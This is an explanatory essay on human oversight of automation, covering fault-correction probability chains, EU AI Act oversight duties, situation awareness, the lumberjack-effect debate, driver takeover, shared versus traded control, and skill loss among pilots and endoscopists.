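Suppose an operator notices 90 per cent of faults, understands 90 per cent of those she notices, decides to act on 80 per cent of those she understands, and succeeds in time in 80 per cent of the cases where she acts. Out of 100 faults, she notices 90, understands 81, acts on about 65 and corrects about 52. In this invented example, someone who is fairly good at every step still leaves nearly half the faults uncorrected.

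In symbols, with *N* for noticing, *U* for understanding, *D* for deciding and *A* for acting effectively in time:

P(corrected) = P(*N*) × P(*U* | *N*) × P(*D* | *N*, *U*) × P(*A* | *N*, *U*, *D*) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.52

The vertical bar means "given", so P(*U* | *N*) is the probability that she understands a fault given that she has noticed it. Each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps, so an employer can measure only the last three with an exercise that begins by announcing a fault. The result is the probability *p*ᵢ in the measure of control described earlier. It applies to one kind of fault, so the same overseer may have a high *p*ᵢ for stuck valves and a low one for faulty sensors.

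A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor. Suppose the company starts to discipline staff who halt the plant without good cause, and the overseer now acts on only 10 per cent of the faults she understands, so that she corrects about 6 per cent of all faults. If the company then buys perfect displays and provides perfect training, so that the other three steps never fail, she will correct 10 per cent. If it instead stops disciplining staff, she will again correct 52 per cent.

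| Case | Notice | Understand | Decide | Act in time | Faults corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 52% |
| Perfect noticing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Fear of punishment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Fear of punishment, all else perfect | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| More sensitive alarm | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50% |

The last row shows that improving one step can damage another. A more sensitive alarm might help the overseer notice 99 per cent of faults instead of 90, but it will probably also sound more often when nothing is wrong. If the false alarms make her doubt the real ones, so that she acts on 70 per cent instead of 80, she corrects slightly fewer faults than before.

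Adding a second overseer can help, but probably less than it would if the two people's errors were independent. If each independently caught 52 per cent of faults, together they would catch 77 per cent. But they probably look at the same screen and had the same training, so they will tend to miss the same faults. Each may also leave the problem to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

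The chain also covers only faulty outputs, so an overseer who rejected everything would score very well on it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and an overseer corrects five of them but also overrides 2 per cent of the 990 sound ones. She has removed five errors and may have introduced about 20. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat catching errors as a less demanding goal than appropriate reliance, in which the overseer intervenes on bad outputs and leaves good ones alone.

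### Limits set in advance

Sometimes no improvement to the overseer can make intervention possible. Boardman and McNeish give several reasons why live supervision may be impossible in war. An enemy may cut communications, one person may have too many machines to follow, or the information may be too complex for anyone to process. Point-defence weapons, which shoot down incoming missiles at close range, may have to respond faster than a person can.

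In these cases people can act beforehand. A commander can decide where and when a weapon may operate and what it may do there, program its responses to particular situations, and set conditions under which it must abort or switch itself off. People then work to understand the possible situations and decide what should happen in them while there is time to think, and leave the machine to detect those situations and act.

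A limit set in advance replaces one set of conditions with another. The commander has to foresee the dangerous situation, and the machine has to detect that it has reached the limit and then stay within it. Suppose the limit covers 70 per cent of dangerous situations and the machine applies it correctly 99 times out of 100. If all the situations are equally harmful, that prevents about 69 per cent of the harm. This is poor compared with an ideal overseer but very good compared with one who has a 5 per cent chance of reacting in time.

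Some limits depend less on foresight than others. If a weapon can fire only over an empty stretch of sea for the next 20 minutes, it cannot hit a town, even if its software fails in a way nobody imagined. A rule against firing at aircraft that transmit a civilian signal covers only the danger its author had in mind, and does not protect an airliner whose transmitter has broken. When nobody can intervene live, it therefore makes sense to rely first on limits of place, time and quantity, which contain the harm from a fault whatever its cause, and then add rules about particular situations.

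Financial markets have adopted limits of this kind. Flemisch and colleagues recount that many stock-trading programs, together with other factors, caused a "flash crash" on 6 May 2010, and that new regulations followed, including automatic pauses in trading when a share's price moves too far too quickly. A pause takes effect even if nobody knows why the price is falling, and it gives people time to find out. It also stops sound trades, as tight limits usually do.

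Boardman and McNeish add that control exercised in advance must account for moral, ethical and legal contingencies before they arise. Many people also share this control, including those who write the requirements, test the system and plan its use. When something goes wrong, it can therefore be harder to say who should have prevented it than when one person had a stop button.

### What the law requires

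The EU's AI Act sets out requirements for both the machine and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
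- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

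These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems built into other products, or serving as their safety components, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

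Together the two articles cover most of the conditions in the table, including awareness, a working means of intervention, ability and authority. Time is not in Article 14's list, although a person with two seconds per case can't use any of the abilities it names. Willingness is also largely missing. Sterz and colleagues explain that the law deals more with what people do than with what they intend, though they note that the Act's large penalties give organisations a strong reason to comply.

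Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 for mixing concrete items, such as the stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limitations. Article 14 mentions only one of the many psychological effects that matter, and it covers the system's output but not its input. An overseer who can interpret a credit score perfectly may still approve a wrong score if she cannot see that the applicant's income is off by a factor of ten. Technical standards are meant to add some detail, but a court can still find that a system that meets a standard falls short of effective oversight.

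The item on over-reliance is the weakest in the list. Telling someone that people tend to trust machines too much does not help her recognise which outputs to distrust. An organisation could meet this item with a one-page notice and not change any probability in the chain.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's weapons directive, 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander who sets the area, duration and permitted targets in advance may satisfy it. British government policy, which Boardman and McNeish quote, similarly opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle".

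This kind of wording can accommodate a point-defence weapon, for which the AI Act's list of abilities would make little sense. But an inspector cannot measure what is "appropriate". Similarly, Boardman and McNeish report that several states consider "meaningful human control" too ambiguous to write into law. A stricter rule could keep the flexibility but require the military to state, for each weapon, which judgments people make, when they make them, and what they know at that point.

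### Does requiring oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policy documents from around the world on human involvement in automated decisions. In a 2022 article, he argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies demand, and that the policies then do harm by lending legitimacy to flawed systems that an agency could not otherwise defend. His objection is stronger because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, organisations often adopt these systems in the hope that the software will decide better than human experts, and then appoint the same experts to catch its mistakes.

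The false reassurance also affects who takes the blame. Boardman and McNeish describe a United Nations debate about "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, although she has little or no power over the outcome. Critics call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She takes the blame for a failure she could not have prevented, which protects the organisation and the designers. DiNapoli observes that putting people in or on the loop offers comfort that humans are ultimately accountable, but Green argues that this comfort may be unjustified.

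Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that giving up on oversight would be a mistake. Human operators have caught errors by automated systems in several studies, and researchers know more than they used to about what helps them do so. These findings show that oversight can work, but they are weak evidence that it will work at a particular agency with a particular system, because the overseers there may not resemble the ones in the studies.

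They also point to designs that combine human and machine judgment more successfully. In one, the software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people who could choose only from the set made more accurate decisions. But this is a weak reply to Green, because the design improves accuracy by restricting what the person may do. If the probability is 95 per cent, the correct answer can be missing from up to one set in 20, and the person then cannot choose it.

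A better reply is that Green's objection applies to rules that require only a human presence, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight. Green still wants machines to be supervised, but he wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on those people as a safeguard. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions could help decide what that evidence should cover. The remaining dispute is whether an organisation may deploy a system and improve its oversight later, or must first show that the oversight works.

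Green seems right about the order when the overseer is part of the case for allowing the system. Suppose a regulator accepts at most 2 wrong decisions in every 100, and an agency's software makes 10. The regulator would refuse the software on its own, but approves it because the agency promises an overseer who will catch nine out of ten errors, which would leave one. If she catches only 52 per cent, about five wrong decisions in every 100 get through.

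## What must an overseer be aware of, and how does automation weaken that awareness?

An overseer may have the skill and authority to correct all of a system's errors but correct only half, because she doesn't notice the others or doesn't understand what they mean. Human-factors researchers would say she lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition most of them use, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next.

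De Winter and colleagues illustrate the levels with a driver passing a parked sports car. She sees that its front wheels point towards the road (level 1), realises that it may pull out (level 2) and expects that she may have to brake (level 3). A driver who sees the wheels but does not realise that the car may pull out has reached only level 1, and he will brake when the car moves, perhaps a second later than she does.

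When a machine does the driving, the overseer has to monitor the machine as well as the road. According to Endsley's *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), the overseer needs to know whether the machine is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is within the conditions its programmers planned for, and whether its actions will serve the overseer's goals.

She also needs mode awareness, which means knowing which operating mode the machine is in and what it will do in that mode. Suppose the sports car pulls out and the driver waits for her cruise control to brake, forgetting that she switched it off a minute ago. She has understood the road but still makes a mode error, an action that would be right if the machine were in a different mode. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, gives the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have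 entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at a typical approach speed of 150 knots is less than 900 feet per minute.

Mode errors become more likely when a machine has many modes and can switch between them by itself. Cars are becoming machines of this kind. De Winter and colleagues note that lane-keeping, emergency braking and traffic-light detection are separate subsystems, and that drivers have trouble telling which are active.

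### How awareness fades

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people respond more slowly and less well when they have to take over a task that automation has been doing. This happens partly because they have been watching instead of acting. A driver who steers by hand has to look at the road to decide her next movement, and if she misjudges a bend, she finds out because the car drifts. If the car steers itself while she watches, she can misjudge the bend and never find out, because the car still steers correctly.

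In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied this with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, took over part of the decision-making, and the amount of control people kept varied by condition. When the expert system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes of this loss, including fading vigilance and changes in feedback, and concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely. The association doesn't prove that low awareness slowed the decisions, since automation might have caused both, but it fits the idea that making decisions keeps a person informed.

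Vigilance, the ability to keep attending when little happens, is a separate problem, and the demands on it can differ widely. Endsley quotes figures for California in 2017 in which Mercedes-Benz's test cars went 4.5 miles between disengagements (occasions when the automation stopped driving) and Waymo's went 5,596. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a Mercedes test driver would have had to take over every nine minutes, while a Waymo driver would have waited about 187 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. Even a driver who knew that a fault would eventually occur could stop paying attention during such a long wait.

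Rare faults also change what people expect. In a simulator study that de Winter and colleagues describe, drivers who took over braked later if the automation had worked every time than if it had worked half the time, perhaps because they expected it to work again. A rare fault can also present too much information at once. A minor incident in a plant may set off dozens of alarms, so the overseer has to rebuild her understanding of the situation when she has the least attention to spare.

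Missing feedback can hide a fault even from an attentive overseer. A pilot who flies by hand feels the aircraft begin to pull to one side. An autopilot may silently correct for the same pull until it reaches its limit and disconnects, leaving the pilot with an aircraft that is already hard to handle. Barshi borrows the phrase "strong, silent, and wrong" for automation like this, and argues that designers who cannot rule out wrong behaviour can at least keep it from being silent. Distance makes the problem worse. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 articles that mention oversight of automated systems, reports that people who monitor ships from the shore find it harder than a crew on board to form an accurate picture of the situation.

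Finally, automation frees attention, which people often turn to something else. De Winter and colleagues cite a study in which drivers using systems such as adaptive cruise control felt comfortable doing other tasks, although the same drivers experienced safety-critical events. They also cite several experiments in which automated driving improved awareness, probably because drivers with a reason to stay attentive used their spare capacity to look around. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and others did not. Because of these mixed findings, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to pool the evidence in a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

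Endsley sums up these effects as the "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. The system as a whole may still become safer. Suppose an old machine needs help 100 times a year and its overseer misses 10 of those occasions. A better machine needs help only 10 times, but its overseer, who is now less aware of what it is doing, misses 6. Missed faults fall from 10 to 6, but anyone who assumed the overseer would still catch nine out of ten would have expected only one.

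### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

If the conundrum is right, each increase in automation should improve results while the machine works and worsen them when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue for the effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"). They base their case on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which several of them had published in 2014.

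In that analysis, automation could increase by doing more of the work at a given stage of a task or by extending to later stages. Hospital equipment that draws attention to a symptom, for instance, might be extended to suggest a diagnosis, then to recommend a treatment, and then to deliver the drug through a pump. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the arrangements from least to most automated, ranked the resulting scores, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that the score always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

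| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, although the average for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. But the individual experiments varied, with awareness falling as automation increased in five, showing no relation in four and rising in two. The analysis also counted some errors, such as following a machine's wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, so its measure of awareness was not entirely separate from performance.

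The most useful result for designers comes from six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that chooses actions. Only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, and in those the correlation between moving to automated choice and performance was −0.90. This suggests that people cope much better with a failure if they have been choosing the actions themselves, even when a machine prepares the information. With only two experiments behind it, the figure is a strong hint at best.

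### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the effect occurs in complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that the meta-analysis drew mostly on students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments tested other people, such as pilots or air traffic controllers. Three of these four measured awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect on that either.

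For their main experiment, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) put licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by following procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Awareness was higher with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

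Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns cases where the support itself breaks down or gives wrong instructions. In the failure scenario, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the crew's support computer kept working. A working computer may well help people deal with a broken valve, and its help may increase with the amount of work it does.

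They also object to the measure of awareness, a questionnaire about which plant parameters were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare performance in normal operation with performance when something went wrong. The crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt, however, did follow the predicted trend. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

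Wickens and colleagues' remaining objection is that the experiment, with eight crews in each condition, had low statistical power, meaning too few participants to detect a real effect reliably. If automation lowered a crew's chance of handling a failure from 80 to 60 per cent, about six of eight crews would succeed without it and five with it, a difference that chance could easily produce or conceal. Low power could therefore explain why the experiment found no effect on failures or workload. It does not explain the rise in awareness well, because the experiment did detect that effect, though only at the edge of statistical significance.

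Training is another possible explanation. Licensed crews know their plant, work as a team and have rehearsed failures, all of which might keep them from falling out of the loop. Yet when Tao (2021) tested emergency procedures for nuclear plants, a high level of automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered awareness, which is almost the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts. *Novices as models of expert operators* reports, from work in a test facility of the US nuclear regulator, that students can stand in for operators when researchers look for workload problems. That weakens a general objection to student participants, but it doesn't show that students and operators lose awareness in the same way.

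The complexity of real tasks may matter more. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined a 1998 simulator study in which experts had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. The two researchers tried to confirm the classification by counting and timing the actions of the plant's automatic devices, but almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. A real plant has hundreds of automatic devices that start and stop as the work changes, so "more automation" may have no single meaning there.

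They also re-examined a 2009 study in which automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. From the performance data, video and interviews, they picked out 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop and had specialists examine them. They did not find the expected decline in performance. This answers part of the objection about the valve, since here the automation was running the plant. But all the crews worked with high automation, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better with less.

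The mismatch between what was automated and what failed seems to be the best explanation for the 2020 result, because it explains both the higher awareness and the lack of harm. An experiment could settle the dispute by giving licensed crews the same procedures and having the computer itself skip a step or show a closed valve as open. The lumberjack effect is well supported for simple tasks, but it will remain unproven for control rooms until someone runs this experiment with enough crews.

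### How long does a driver need to take over?

Driving researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of how quickly drivers take over when an automated car asks them to. Under what the car industry calls Level 3 automation, the driver may do other things but must take over on request. De Winter and colleagues mention a 2019 review that found 129 experiments on this question, and a later review of 189 studies on the design of takeover warnings.

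How long drivers need depends on what taking over includes. De Winter and colleagues report that engineers typically discuss a warning of 10 to 30 seconds. Mercedes-Benz's first Level 3 system, for certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 kilometres an hour, was designed to give 10 seconds, in which a car at that speed covers about 170 metres. According to a 2019 review by Biondi and colleagues, quoted by Saghafian and colleagues, people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over, in which the same car would cover 450 metres. The figures can both be right, because a driver can put her hands on the wheel well before she knows what the cars around her are doing. An experiment that measures the time until she first moves the wheel therefore measures only how fast she starts to perform control.

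Some drivers in simulators fail to take over in time. Mistakes are common with short warnings but become uncommon as the warning gets longer. A warning helps only if the car detects the problem, though. If the car misreads the lane markings and keeps driving without a warning, the driver has to notice the fault herself, and takeover times measured from an alarm don't include this step. Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody gets hurt and participants may expect something to happen, so de Winter and colleagues call for data from real driving.

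### What restores awareness

The most direct remedy for missing feedback is a better display. Barshi wants automated systems to indicate what state they are in, when they are about to change state, and when the conditions for an expected change are not met. The last is the easiest to overlook. If an aircraft is supposed to switch to following its planned route but has not met the conditions, a display of the current mode is accurate, but the pilot can easily misread it because she expects the switch to have happened. A message that the switch is still pending would correct her mistake.

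Displays that show what automation is doing have worked in some settings. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that they brought the expected benefits when individual plant components were automated, but a third experiment did not reproduce those benefits for automation that carried out the steps of a procedure. This may be because a display can show a pump controller's whole job with one reading and a target, whereas an operator following an automated procedure needs to know which steps are done, which come next and why. Information can also reach people through other senses. Saghafian and colleagues cite work on automated cars in which vibrations against the body directed attention better than sounds or images.

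A good display doesn't help someone who has stopped looking at it. Barshi therefore asks air traffic controllers to keep up a "proper paranoia", remembering that even very reliable machines may do something unexpected at any minute. This is sensible advice, but it relies on people overcoming fading vigilance by willpower. If they were also trained to recognize when the machine is likely to go wrong, they would at least know when to make the effort.

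Another approach is to keep the person partly active. Endsley and Kaber tested intermediate levels of automation for this purpose in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). More automation tended to go with better awareness but also with a higher workload, which a simple theory would not predict. The meta-analysis found no level that gave the benefits of automation without some drawback when the automation failed. Its best advice was to leave people who may have to take over some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

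Activity keeps an overseer aware only if it involves a decision. A clerk who clicks "approve" every minute is busy all day but learns nothing about the claims. If she had to write down her own decision before seeing the computer's, she would need to read each claim, but this would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

### Shared or traded control

Researchers disagree about whether drivers stay more active under shared control, in which person and machine act at the same time, or traded control, in which they take turns. De Winter and colleagues present the dispute as a debate. David Abbink argues for haptic shared control, in which a motor applies a light force to the steering wheel in the direction the automation would steer. The driver can go along with the force or push against it without switching the automation off. Abbink expects this to preserve awareness, because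 the driver feels which way the automation would steer and notices at once when it stops helping.

His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment in which the automation's sensors failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all the drivers with traded control left the road. Joost de Winter, who argues for traded control, replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare. His reply is fair to a point. The experiment does show how badly a silent failure can end under traded control, but comparing the two designs overall also requires knowing how often such failures happen.

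De Winter also argues that shared control brings little benefit for the effort it requires from the driver. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with shared control and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which could cancel some of the gain in safety. Shared control can even cause mode errors, because when driver and machine agree, the force on the wheel may be too weak for the driver to feel whether the system is on.

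De Winter's strongest numbers are based on another simulator study of emergencies, in which the automation steered to avoid a pedestrian but sometimes did nothing or steered into oncoming traffic. He estimated that if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of 1,000 emergencies and into traffic in the rest, there would be 10 collisions with traded control, 55 with strong shared control and 228 with weak shared control. Shared control leads to more collisions because a driver who reacts badly can spoil a correct manoeuvre.

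These figures are weak evidence about ordinary driving, where a person has longer to react and automation can fail in many more ways. Abbink would leave such systems out of the debate. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, acts when a crash may be less than a second away, and no driver relies on it to follow the car in front.

Abbink concedes that emergency systems can save lives by acting alone, that drivers may still take more risks under shared control, and that traded control will be best once car makers take responsibility for what happens while the automation is on. De Winter concedes that lost awareness and over-reliance are critical problems of traded control and have contributed to crashes. He also accepts that, in the emergency study, traded control led to more collisions when the automation did nothing or steered the wrong way.

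Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, considers Abbink's claim that physical contact keeps drivers mentally engaged plausible but finds little evidence for it. After months of use, a driver might be holding the wheel while thinking about something else. He also objects to de Winter's use of human error as an argument for automation, because the law already makes drivers responsible for nearly everything that happens in a car that works as designed.

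Petermeijer's answer depends on how much warning the car can give. On a motorway, a capable system can often predict when it will reach its limits and can stop safely if the driver does not respond, so traded control makes sense. In a city, nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have to respond, so he recommends either shared control or traded control with the driver's hands always near the wheel. In the densest traffic, he expects drivers would have to switch off even shared control and steer themselves.

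## What happens to an overseer's skills when the machine does the work?

Petermeijer's advice that drivers steer for themselves in the densest traffic assumes that they are still able to. If the car does all the easy driving, they will have to steer in the worst conditions without having practised in easier ones. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and cockpits.

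### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave her the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tend to include the abnormal situations that nobody can write rules for in advance. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of her job, which makes the hard parts harder.

Bainbridge first explains how operators lose manual skill. When an experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level, she makes a few well-timed adjustments and the output rises smoothly. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Because this timing fades without use, an expert who has only watched for several years may be a novice again. If the output starts to swing after she takes over, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her correction. Since people usually take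 over when something is already wrong, she also needs more skill than she did when she ran the plant by hand.

Diagnosis depends on knowledge of how the plant behaves. People acquire this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall it quickly only if they use it often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that experience. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A refresher course may be enough for former manual operators who have lost a skill, but not for successors who may never have learned it.

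Calling a more experienced colleague doesn't solve the problem, because that colleague needs practice too. The operator also can't simply check the computer's decisions if her employer installed it because human judgment was not good enough. Bainbridge thought the operator could at most judge whether those decisions looked acceptable overall.

Her last irony is that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training. An operator who has to step in every week gets about 50 chances a year to practice, while one who steps in once every five years gets almost none.

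### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument and does not establish which skills fade fastest. In a 1971 study, researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

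Airline pilots today fly constantly, but with automation. To find out what that does to their skills, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator and took the automation away piece by piece. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that tells the pilot which way to steer.)

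The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Without either system, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses while arriving at the airport. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in those busy few minutes.

Navigation went much worse. When the researchers took away the computer that follows the route, only one of the 16 pilots made no navigation errors. Fifteen still knew how to tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

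The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

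These pilots were good at noticing problems but weaker at understanding them, deciding what to do and acting. Even a correct diagnosis of the airspeed fault didn't prevent further problems. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

The experiment cannot prove that automation caused these weaknesses, because Casner and colleagues had neither the pilots' earlier scores nor a comparison group flying without automation. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing strange failures. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more often from the flight also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills. This is plausible, but less capable pilots may also be the ones whose thoughts drift.

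Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested the effect of recent practice more directly by asking 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, followed the radio guidance to the runway less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than time since flight school. De Winter and colleagues caution that the two groups flew different classes of aircraft, and that a poor score may reflect too little initial practice rather than forgetting.

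The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an altitude, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviation, which also picks up slight rustiness. Pilots also look worse against a stricter standard. When Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, they performed all five below the level required for a US airline pilot's certificate. They believed that their skills were still high, so they would have had little reason to ask for practice.

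Manual skill can at least return quickly. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointed straight ahead. When they came back one or two years later, they had become worse but recovered within about 15 minutes. That is reassuring for someone returning to manual work on an ordinary day, but it doesn't help a driver who has ten seconds to take over.

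### Did AI make doctors worse at finding polyps?

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor searches. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who are used to this help perform without it.

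Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without AI in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31 per cent lower.

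The fall in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the comparison rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that this extra workload could itself have lowered detection. The fall was also largest at the centre with the best initial detection rate, and unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

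Another of the study's figures suggests a wider change at the centres. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which is lower than their unaided rate a few months earlier. The difference could be chance, but if it is real, a loss of unaided skill explains it poorly, because the doctors had the machine's help. Fatigue or a different mix of patients would explain both this fall and the fall in the unaided rate.

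Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and kept practising without AI, doing 648 unaided colonoscopies in the later period, only 18 per cent fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. If doctors had become used to waiting for the marker, the problem would be inattention, which may need a different remedy from lost skill.

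A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The odds of finding one could plausibly have changed by anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise between the first and last periods, so the trial does not rule out a modest loss. A loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely for these doctors, although the two studies used different AI systems and counted different growths.

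The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues call that study "hypothesis-generating", which seems right given the Norwegian result.

### People who never learn the skill

In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) distinguish the decay of an expert's skill from a learner's failure to develop one. They note that skills requiring a lot of thought decay faster than mainly physical ones, and that AI assistants imitate thinking far more than older automation did. If so, AI assistance affects the skills that decay faster.

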